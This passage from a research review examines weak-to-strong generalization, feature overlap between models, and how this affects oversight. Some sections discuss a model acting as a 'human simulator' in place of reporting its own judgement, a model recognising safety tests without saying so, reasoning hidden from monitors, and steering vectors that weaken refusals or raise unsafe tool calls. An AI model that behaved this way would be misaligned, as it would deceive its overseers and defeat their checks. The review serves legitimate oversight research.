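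The agents could check their PGR against the correct answers as often as they liked, but someone supervising a model more capable than themselves could not. The agents' methods also did less well in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but 0.47 on checking code, and that the second best made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise. The main experiment used only one pair of models, so it does not show what happens as the capability gap widens.

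One of the agents' methods, which achieved a PGR of 0.93, shows that the student may need little information from its supervisor. Without using labels, it searches the student's activations for a direction that separates the better reply from the worse one. The search can't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples. It then trains mainly on examples where the direction and the supervisor agree.

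This fits the explanation that weak labels bring out what the student already represents. It also suggests that training might fail when the student's own preferences are weak. Wen and colleagues tried a method on Sonnet 4 that corrects the supervisor's labels using the student's preferences between replies, and they found those preferences too weak to help much.

### How a student can be more accurate than its labels

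Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example simple enough to work through by hand. The correct label $y$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has a feature equal to $y$. The supervisor has only a noisy version of it,

$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\, y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\, \zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is noise that is independent of $y$, also with variance 1, and $\eta$ is the share of the feature's variance that comes from $y$. (Both models also have many dimensions of irrelevant noise, which barely affect predictions on new data.)

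After training on correct labels, the supervisor makes the best prediction it can from $q$:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{supervisor}} = \sqrt{\eta}\, q = \eta\, y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\, \zeta$$

Its average squared error is $(1-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$, which simplifies to $1-\eta$.

The student then learns to predict the supervisor's output from $y$. The first part of that output is a multiple of $y$, so the student can learn it. The second part is independent of $y$, so it averages out over many examples. The student therefore predicts $\eta y$, with an error of $(1-\eta)^2$. With $\eta = 0.8$, the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's is 0.04. The ceiling error is zero, so the PGR is 0.8. The remaining error is harmless for many purposes, because $0.8y$ orders inputs the same way $y$ does.

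All of this depends on the noise being independent of the student's features. To see why, suppose the student has one more feature, unrelated to $y$, whose correlation with $\zeta$ is $\rho$. The student can now use this feature to predict part of the supervisor's mistakes, and training rewards it for doing so. Its error becomes $(1-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)\rho^2$. With $\eta = 0.8$:

| Correlation with the supervisor's noise | Student's error | PGR |
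|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the last row, the student has all of the supervisor's features, so it reproduces the supervisor's labels exactly. More labels would not help, because the errors in the table already assume unlimited data. In the original example, the student does better than its supervisor partly because it lacks a feature the supervisor has.

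Xue and colleagues prove a general version. Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be (approximately) projections onto the patterns of labels that the supervisor and the student can produce from their main features, and let $y$ now be the list of correct labels for $n$ examples. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of its ceiling is then about

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert P_s (I - P_w)\, y \rVert^2$$

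The term $(I - P_w)\,y$ is the supervisor's error, the part of the correct answer that it can't produce. Applying $P_s$ removes the part of this error that the student can't represent, so the student reproduces only the rest.

### When both models have the deciding feature

How much a stronger model can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels depends on which of the two has the feature that determines the correct label. The easiest case is when both have it, as in judging whether a film review is positive. The stronger model then only has to pick out that feature from the others it has.

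Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a weaker supervisor can train a stronger student with relatively few labels. They study two-layer networks on a task that depends on a single direction in the input. The student starts out knowing only an $s$-dimensional subspace that contains the direction. The number of labels it needs to find the direction is roughly proportional to $s^{3/2}$, however many dimensions the full input has.

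However, Awano and Suzuki's theorem does not cover a supervisor that lacks the feature, because they assume that the supervisor has already learned the direction almost exactly. The supervisor's errors also limit how precisely the student can find that direction. The theorem does explain how a specialised weak model can point a general one towards the right feature.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, also assume that both models can represent the task well. In their theory, the supervisor makes mistakes mainly because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Suppose its task-relevant features span $d_w$ dimensions, the student's span $d_s$, and the two have $d_{\wedge}$ dimensions in common. If the student trains on $N$ weak labels, the part of its error that comes from noise, relative to the supervisor's, is

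$$\frac{d_{\wedge} + \frac{d_s}{N}\left(d_w - d_{\wedge}\right)}{d_w}$$

In the dimensions they have in common, the student inherits the supervisor's noise in full, and more weak labels don't help. In the supervisor's other dimensions, the noise shrinks as $N$ grows. Dong and colleagues simulated a student with 100 dimensions and a supervisor with 200. For $N = 1{,}000$, the formula gives:

| Dimensions in common | Student's noise error, relative to the supervisor's |
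|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 51% |

In the simulations, too, less overlap led to a higher PGR. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with naming a car's brand from a photograph. If the supervisor uses the car's design and the student uses its logo, the supervisor's mistakes about designs act as random noise for the student, which can average them out.

This advantage comes from reducing noise, so it disappears when there is little noise. In a simulation with very low label noise, the student could fail to outperform its supervisor. The theory also doesn't support using a supervisor that lacks the features a task requires, because it applies only to supervisors with enough features to do the task well.

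### When only the student has it, but a shared feature correlates with it

A supervisor that lacks the deciding feature may still have one that correlates with it. In the example from Xue and colleagues, the supervisor lacks the deciding feature $y$ but has the correlated feature $q$, and the student recovers a share $\eta$ of the performance gap. This performance gap recovered (PGR) falls as the correlation weakens, from 0.5 at $\eta = 0.5$ to 0.2 at $\eta = 0.2$.

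Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace such correlations to individual training examples. Some examples contain an easy pattern that both models can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The *overlap density* is the share of examples that contain both. It is a property of the data and doesn't measure how many features two models share.

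Suppose a supervisor and a student must judge whether 1,000 programs are secure. Of these, 600 contain only an easy clue, 200 contain both an easy and a hard clue, and 200 contain only a hard one. The supervisor correctly labels 95% of the programs with an easy clue and guesses on the rest, so its overall accuracy is about 86%. The student can learn what the hard clue means from the 200 programs with both clues, because the supervisor's labels for them are reliable. If it then applies the hard clue with 95% accuracy, its overall accuracy rises to 95%. Without the programs that contain both clues, the hard clue would appear only alongside random labels, and the student could learn nothing from it.

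Shin and colleagues report that, in experiments with pretrained models, weak-to-strong generalization tracks overlap density. They also propose a way to find the useful examples. Their method sets aside examples on which the supervisor is unsure, which probably contain only the hard pattern, and then looks for confidently labelled examples that resemble them. One of the methods that Wen and colleagues' agents found has the same name and a PGR of 0.75, but it instead keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the student's activations.

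Still, examples with both clues don't force the student to learn the hard one. The easy clue predicts their labels just as well, so a student could rely on it alone and end up no better than its supervisor. Shin and colleagues' theorem avoids this by assuming that the student treats similar inputs alike, and that programs with both clues are similar enough to those with only the hard one. Weak labels can show that the hard clue predicts the right answer, but not that it does so better than the easy one.

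### When nothing the supervisor has correlates with it

If the deciding feature is unrelated to everything the supervisor represents, the labels carry no information about it. In the example from Xue and colleagues, this means $\eta = 0$, and the student's error is as large as the supervisor's.

A supervisor might rate code by how clearly it is written, while its student can also recognise a well-hidden backdoor. If backdoors are equally common in clear and unclear code, code with a backdoor gets the same average rating as code without one. With enough labels, the student learns that backdoors make no difference to the rating. If the student would otherwise have avoided backdoors, learning this is worse than learning nothing.

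A student can outperform a supervisor that lacks some of its features, but only because of what the student knew beforehand. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse a student that already uses a hard feature from its original training and learns an easy, specialised one from the supervisor. The student ends up with both features, while the supervisor has only the easy one. They prove this for a single step of training, and note that training for too long can make the student forget the hard feature. In Awano and Suzuki's model, features for other tasks largely survive longer training if enough of the network serves those tasks.

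Weak supervision can still work when the models share a smaller fraction of their features. If small models have the most widely used features, as the nested-set prediction implies, both models will have the deciding feature for many ordinary tasks. The risk is in tasks that depend on rare features, because few examples will contain such a feature and even fewer will also contain an easy clue.

This might explain why recovery fell with student size in chess but rose in text classification. The best move in a difficult puzzle could depend on patterns that a small model does not represent even roughly, whereas the sentiment of a review probably does not depend on such patterns. This is a guess, because Burns and colleagues did not measure features.

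### Does feature overlap predict recovery?

No published experiment appears to have measured both the share of matching SAE features and the PGR for the same models. Xue and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned Qwen-7B on labels from 28 smaller language models, using science exam questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. For each supervisor, they used the two models' activations to estimate the size of $P_s(I - P_w)$, which is large when the student can represent something that the supervisor can't.

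Students made fewer errors when their supervisors missed less by this measure, and the correlation was strong on all three datasets. Among the supervisors with smaller activations, the measure predicted the student's error well, but activation size did not.

This is good evidence that representations matter, but it does not show how feature overlap affects recovery. Xue and colleagues compared the measure with the student's error rather than with the PGR. A supervisor that misses less is probably also more accurate, so its student could make fewer errors without recovering a larger share of the gap. The measure also depends only on the direction in which the supervisor falls furthest short, so it would hardly change if the supervisor lacked a thousand such features instead of one. Finally, they varied the supervisor and kept the student fixed, but the shared fraction falls when the student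 grows.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that students gained more on tasks where the two models' answers differed more. Dong and colleagues likewise found that a smaller overlap was better. These results are compatible with those of Xue and colleagues if a single figure for overlap reflects both shared features that determine the correct label, which help the student, and shared features that produce the supervisor's mistakes, which hurt it.

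In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes.

### Learning to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes

When coverage is high, the student has most of the supervisor's features, including those behind the supervisor's mistakes. Training on weak labels also rewards the student for matching those mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited labels and no other constraint, the student would copy the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0.

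The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must agree on a wrong answer at least 10% of the time.

Copying also increased during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On text classification, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

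In theory and in other experiments, more training on weak labels can harm the student. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse small image networks in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and find that, with plenty of data, the student first corrects the supervisor's labels but can later get worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which adding labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even with a large capacity gap.

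It is therefore surprising that Burns and colleagues found larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. This would make sense if large models replace some of a small model's features instead of keeping them all. For instance, if the supervisor memorised sums but the student learned to add, the student may have no feature that predicts which sums the supervisor will get wrong, which would make those errors harder to copy.

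Human supervisors may not benefit from this protection. Language models learn from so much human writing that a capable one probably represents typical human mistakes very well. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiment had not previously trained on their small supervisors' outputs. The researchers warn that this may have made imitation easier to avoid than it would be with human supervisors, and so may have inflated their results.

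One way to reduce copying is to make the student rely less on the labels, as the confidence loss does. Another is to avoid imitating a weak model's outputs altogether. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes two weak models, one better than the other at a task, and transfers the difference between them to the student. The two models may share many limitations, and subtracting one from the other should remove some of them.

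Without any correct labels, it can be impossible to tell whether training has helped. Li and Cai describe two situations with the same inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students. The student trained by the first supervisor is better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. A few correct labels are enough to tell the situations apart. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how many dimensions the student has.

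### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues posed the theoretical problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report information it has when its supervisor can't check the answer. Burns and colleagues see their experiments as a way to study such problems in practice. The main worry they take from Christiano and colleagues' work is that a model could become a *human simulator*, learning to predict what a person would say instead of giving its own best answer.

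A student model could learn either to report its own judgement or to predict the supervisor's. These strategies give different answers only where the supervisor is wrong, and there the labels reward predicting the supervisor's answer. Discarding examples on which the supervisor is unsure would reduce the pressure to imitate it, but the remaining labels would still fit both strategies equally well.

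The difficulty with the easy and hard clues applies more generally. The student can simulate the supervisor only if it represents whatever determines the supervisor's answers, which is more likely when coverage is high. It has to use features the supervisor may lack to report its own judgement, and we can't tell from the labels whether those features are better.

The problem is harder still if the student has no feature for the concept the supervisor is labeling. Suppose a person labels substances as poisonous or safe, while the student represents how each molecule binds to hundreds of proteins and has no single feature for "poisonous". The student must learn to translate its features into the person's concept. Many translations could fit the labels for familiar substances but give different answers for a new one, and the person could not tell which was right.

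Some evidence suggests that weak labels can help a student form such a translation. On a subset of their text-classification tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on the student's final activations using correct labels. The probe averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model, so a single direction did not fully capture the right answer. Fine-tuning the student on weak labels made the correct answer easier to read from its activations, and a new probe trained on correct labels then reached 78%.

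However, this is a fairly easy test of translation. The tasks used ordinary human categories, such as whether a review is positive, which are common in the student's original training text. Finding the improved direction also required correct labels, which would not exist for a question that no person can answer.

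## Does more overlap make a stronger model easier to oversee?

Feature overlap makes some kinds of oversight easier and others harder. If a small and a large model share a safety-relevant feature, researchers can find it in the small model, where experiments take less compute, and transfer a probe or steering vector to the large one. However, a supervisor that resembles the model it checks is more likely to share its mistakes, and therefore to miss them.

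### Carrying safety tools to a larger model

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map can connect the activations of models that share a tokenizer and training data. They imagine one universal set of features, which each model compresses into its own activation space. If $c(x)$ lists how strongly the text $x$ activates each universal feature, the small and large models' activations are

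$$h_S = C_S\, c(x) + b_S, \qquad h_L = C_L\, c(x) + b_L$$

where $C_S$ and $C_L$ contain the two models' directions for those features. If the small model's compression loses little, a linear map can undo it and apply the large model's compression instead.

The same $c(x)$ appears in both equations, so the derivation assumes that both models have every feature. If the large model has extra features, with strengths $z_j$ and directions $a_j$, its activations are instead

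$$h_L \approx A h_S + p + \sum_{j \in L \setminus S} z_j\, a_j$$

and the map cannot supply the last term, except where the extra features correlate with shared ones. As in the stitching experiments, successful transfer is therefore no evidence about how many extra features the large model has.

Bello and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They found a steering vector for refusal by comparing a model's activations on 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests. The 2B model's vector, mapped into the 9B model, weakened refusals about as well as the 9B model's own vector did. They plot the results against steering strength but give no overall success rate. Each point averages only 15 answers, so its standard error can reach 13 percentage points, and the test could miss a moderate difference between the two vectors. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions about behaviour,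 the mapped vectors and the 9B model's own vectors had highly correlated effects for most tasks.

Their more direct evidence for shared features is weak. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 SAE decoder directions to the 2B model's, and got a total error of about 114, which they consider small. But the fit pairs latents by their position in the two dictionaries, and separately trained SAEs order their latents arbitrarily. If every decoder direction has length 1, as is common, the 2B model's directions have a total size of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Fitting them with 3,584 unrelated predictors would leave an error of about

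$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113$$

so the fit looks no better than chance. Random matrices gave much larger errors in their comparison, but perhaps only because those matrices had larger entries.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tried a harder transfer, to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They studied models that can call software tools, for example to filter job applicants. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the harmful call. In each small model, the researchers looked for a direction along which activations varied with the share of unsafe calls. They then used only harmless inputs to learn a linear map from the small model to a larger one in the same family, and applied it to the direction. The table shows how far steering changed the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points.

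| Small and large model | Towards unsafe calls, borrowed direction | Towards unsafe calls, large model's own direction | Away from unsafe calls, borrowed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B and 27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | Not tested |
| Ministral-3-8B and 14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

Every intervention in the study changed accuracy on legitimate tool use by less than 3 points. The borrowed direction was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the large model's own, but the researchers chose the steering strength for each one separately, so the comparison is not exact.

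The increases in unsafe calls are poor evidence that a specific feature carried over. In the 70B Llama model, a control direction built from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.50 points, more than the real direction did. Many directions may disrupt refusal without representing anything about unsafe calls. The reductions matter more for oversight, but their measured size depends on which AI judge scores the calls. For the 70B model, the reductions ranged from about 12 to 39 points across three judges, and two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the cases in an audit.

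All three maps also kept only the 256 dimensions of each model's activations that varied most on harmless inputs. These are enough to capture a broad tendency such as refusal, but a feature that is active only when someone asks for help with a bioweapon might barely register in them. The map could then lose that feature even if both models have it.

### What a borrowed probe cannot detect

A probe from a small model cannot detect a concept that the small model never represented, even with a perfect map. To use the probe on a large model, we map the large model's activations down to the small model's space and apply the probe there. Suppose the map reproduces exactly what the small model's activations would have been. With $b_i$ as the small model's direction for feature $i$, and $w$ as the probe's direction, the reading is

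$$w \cdot h_S = \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, (w \cdot b_i)$$

plus a constant. Features that only the large model has do not appear in the sum.

For example, a deception probe trained on a small model might respond to plain falsehoods. A larger model might also have a feature for statements that are true but misleading. If the small model has nothing similar, that feature would not affect the probe's reading. The probe could still detect some cases where misleading statements occur alongside falsehoods, but it would miss cases with only true statements.

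Someone with labelled examples of misleading statements could train a probe directly on the large model. Reusing a probe from the small model therefore saves work on concepts the small model has, but does not extend oversight to concepts it lacks. People could use the features that a crosscoder finds only in the large model to decide which new probes to train, although they would still need to work out what those features mean.

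### Why a similar supervisor misses mistakes

A supervisor can also check a model by answering the same questions and looking for disagreements. This fails when both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often that happens by counting how often two models' answers match on questions both got wrong. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, and leaving out the correct answers removes that effect.

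Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated students would agree on wrong answers more often than chance.

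Pairs of more accurate models agreed more. Kim and colleagues' regressions let us estimate how agreement changes when only one model improves. In the table, a weak model is one standard deviation below average accuracy and a strong model is one above. The two models come from different companies, and other characteristics are held constant.

| Pair | Same wrong answer, Helm | Same wrong answer, HuggingFace |
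|---|---|---|
| Weak and weak | 52% | 39% |
| Weak and strong | 58% | 38% |
| Strong and strong | 74% | 45% |

When one model stays weak and the other improves, agreement rises a little on Helm and hardly changes on HuggingFace. Most of the increase comes from pairs in which both models are strong. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the increase. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions account for up to 30% of the apparent mistakes by a model with 90% accuracy, but at most 7.5% for a model with 60% accuracy. Two accurate models would often agree on such questions because both are right.

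Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA). Observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the chance that two models pick the same option if each chooses according to its own probabilities. The measure compares this with the agreement we would expect from two independent models. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has $n$ options,

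$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models with 80% accuracy agree on 75% of four-option questions, and two with 90% accuracy agree on 86%. Expected agreement is about 65% for the first pair and 81% for the second, so CAPA falls from 0.28 to 0.25 even though raw agreement rises.

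Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Like much of the evidence on converging representations, the study compares strong models with one another rather than with a fixed weak one.

An invented example shows how shared mistakes weaken oversight. A strong model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A supervisor with 70% accuracy answers the same questions and flags every disagreement.

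| Strong model's mistakes on which the supervisor is also wrong | How often they then give the same wrong answer | Mistakes missed, out of 100 | Correct answers flagged, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 10 | 270 |
| 30% | 60% | 18 | 270 |
| 90% | 60% | 54 | 210 |

The top row assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. The bottom row is more realistic if questions vary a lot in difficulty, because the weak model will then usually fail the questions that the strong model fails. Kim and colleagues' measure captures only how often the models' wrong answers match, while CAPA also depends on how often both models are wrong on the same questions.

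The last column shows that the supervisor also flags far more correct answers than mistakes, because it disagrees with the strong model whenever the strong model is right and the supervisor is wrong. Consistent with this, when Kim and colleagues used models' own answers to grade other models, the graders underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones. A very different supervisor would miss fewer mistakes, but would not fix the problem of flagging correct answers.

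Similarity also biases judges that assess written answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it judged was 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because better models are also more similar to the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, which is still a substantial bias.

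### Do shared mistakes mean shared features?

Two models can make the same mistakes without having the same features. If both lack the feature that a question requires, both may fail, but this alone doesn't explain why they would choose the same wrong answer. Agreement on one wrong option suggests that they share something misleading, such as a false claim in both models' training data or a feature for a superficial clue.

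Different mistakes also don't prove that features differ. Two models with the same features could answer differently, because a model can represent a property without using it. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues compared features directly.

As with similarity scores, strong models' mistakes could become more alike while the fraction of shared features falls, because a large model's features for rare subjects may never affect its answers on these benchmarks.

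### What a small model lacks and what a person cannot understand

A person may easily understand a feature that a small model lacks. For example, a small model might have no feature for irony in legal writing, which a lawyer would recognise at once. Even small models may also track statistical patterns in text that people have no words for. The fraction of features two models share therefore does not measure how much of the larger one a person could understand.

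Some evidence suggests that people can understand much of what large models represent. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are interpretable in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread much of the early evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the result important but warns that it does not mean researchers will soon solve interpretability. Describing a neuron's main job is also easier than understanding how thousands of neurons combine to produce a decision.

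Chess offers a test of whether people can learn concepts that they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered. For each concept, they looked for the sparsest direction $v$ that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step:

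$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and of a worse one. For some concepts, such as avoiding a threat, the inequality is reversed.

They then filtered the concepts in two ways. A concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. It also had to fit the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest and left under 2% of the original candidates.

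Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
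| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Each stage had four puzzles per concept, and the grandmasters gave five, three, two and one more correct answers after the lesson than before it. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so easier puzzles in the last stage or growing familiarity with AlphaZero's style could account for some of the improvement. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before a lesson on valuing space over material, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

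The study supports the claim that experts can learn some concepts from a stronger system. It does not show that people could learn most of them, because the teachability filter had already removed nearly all the candidates. The novelty test is also indirect, since it measures whether a concept fits AlphaZero's activations on human games rather than whether a grandmaster already has it.

Language models' concepts could be easier to teach than AlphaZero's, because the models learn from human writing and so probably share more concepts with people. But they could also be harder to teach. A chess player can check a new idea by playing out the moves, while there may be no comparable way to check a language model's judgement about a political strategy or a biological hypothesis. A supervisor worried about deception also cannot assume that the model it is learning from is giving honest examples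 of its best work, as the grandmasters safely could with AlphaZero.

### Turning activations into text

A tool that describes activations in words might let a supervisor learn about features it lacks. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation vector into a written explanation. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the vector from that explanation alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together to minimise

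$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ is the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool's explanations indicated that the model recognized a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model stated this close to 0% of the time in most of them.

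Such tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Its production monitors now rely partly on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

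A simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens outputs tokens, so a concept that has no word would at best appear as a group of loosely related words.

A verbalizer could in principle describe a feature that no weaker model has, because it starts as a copy of the large model, with all of its features, and can combine familiar words to explain an unfamiliar idea. In the forum post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt compares interpretation to a party game in which players describe a secret word using only 33 permitted words. tsogt concludes from the convergence of representations that weaker models can interpret larger ones.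 The game is a better argument than convergence, since it shows that a listener can identify something the speaker has no direct word for. But the players win by recognising a concept they already share, such as chocolate.

Training does not ensure that the explanations cover rare features or make sense to a weaker reader. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation from it. As with SAEs, this only slightly penalizes the verbalizer for omitting features that contribute little variance. The reconstructor also has the large model's features, so it may rebuild the activation from a phrase that a person would find meaningless or misread.

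The AlphaZero experiment suggests a way to test whether a reader has learned a concept from an explanation. After reading it, a person or a weaker model could try to predict which new texts will activate the feature, just as the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles. If their predictions are no better than before they read the explanation, they have not learned the concept from it, even if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation accurately.
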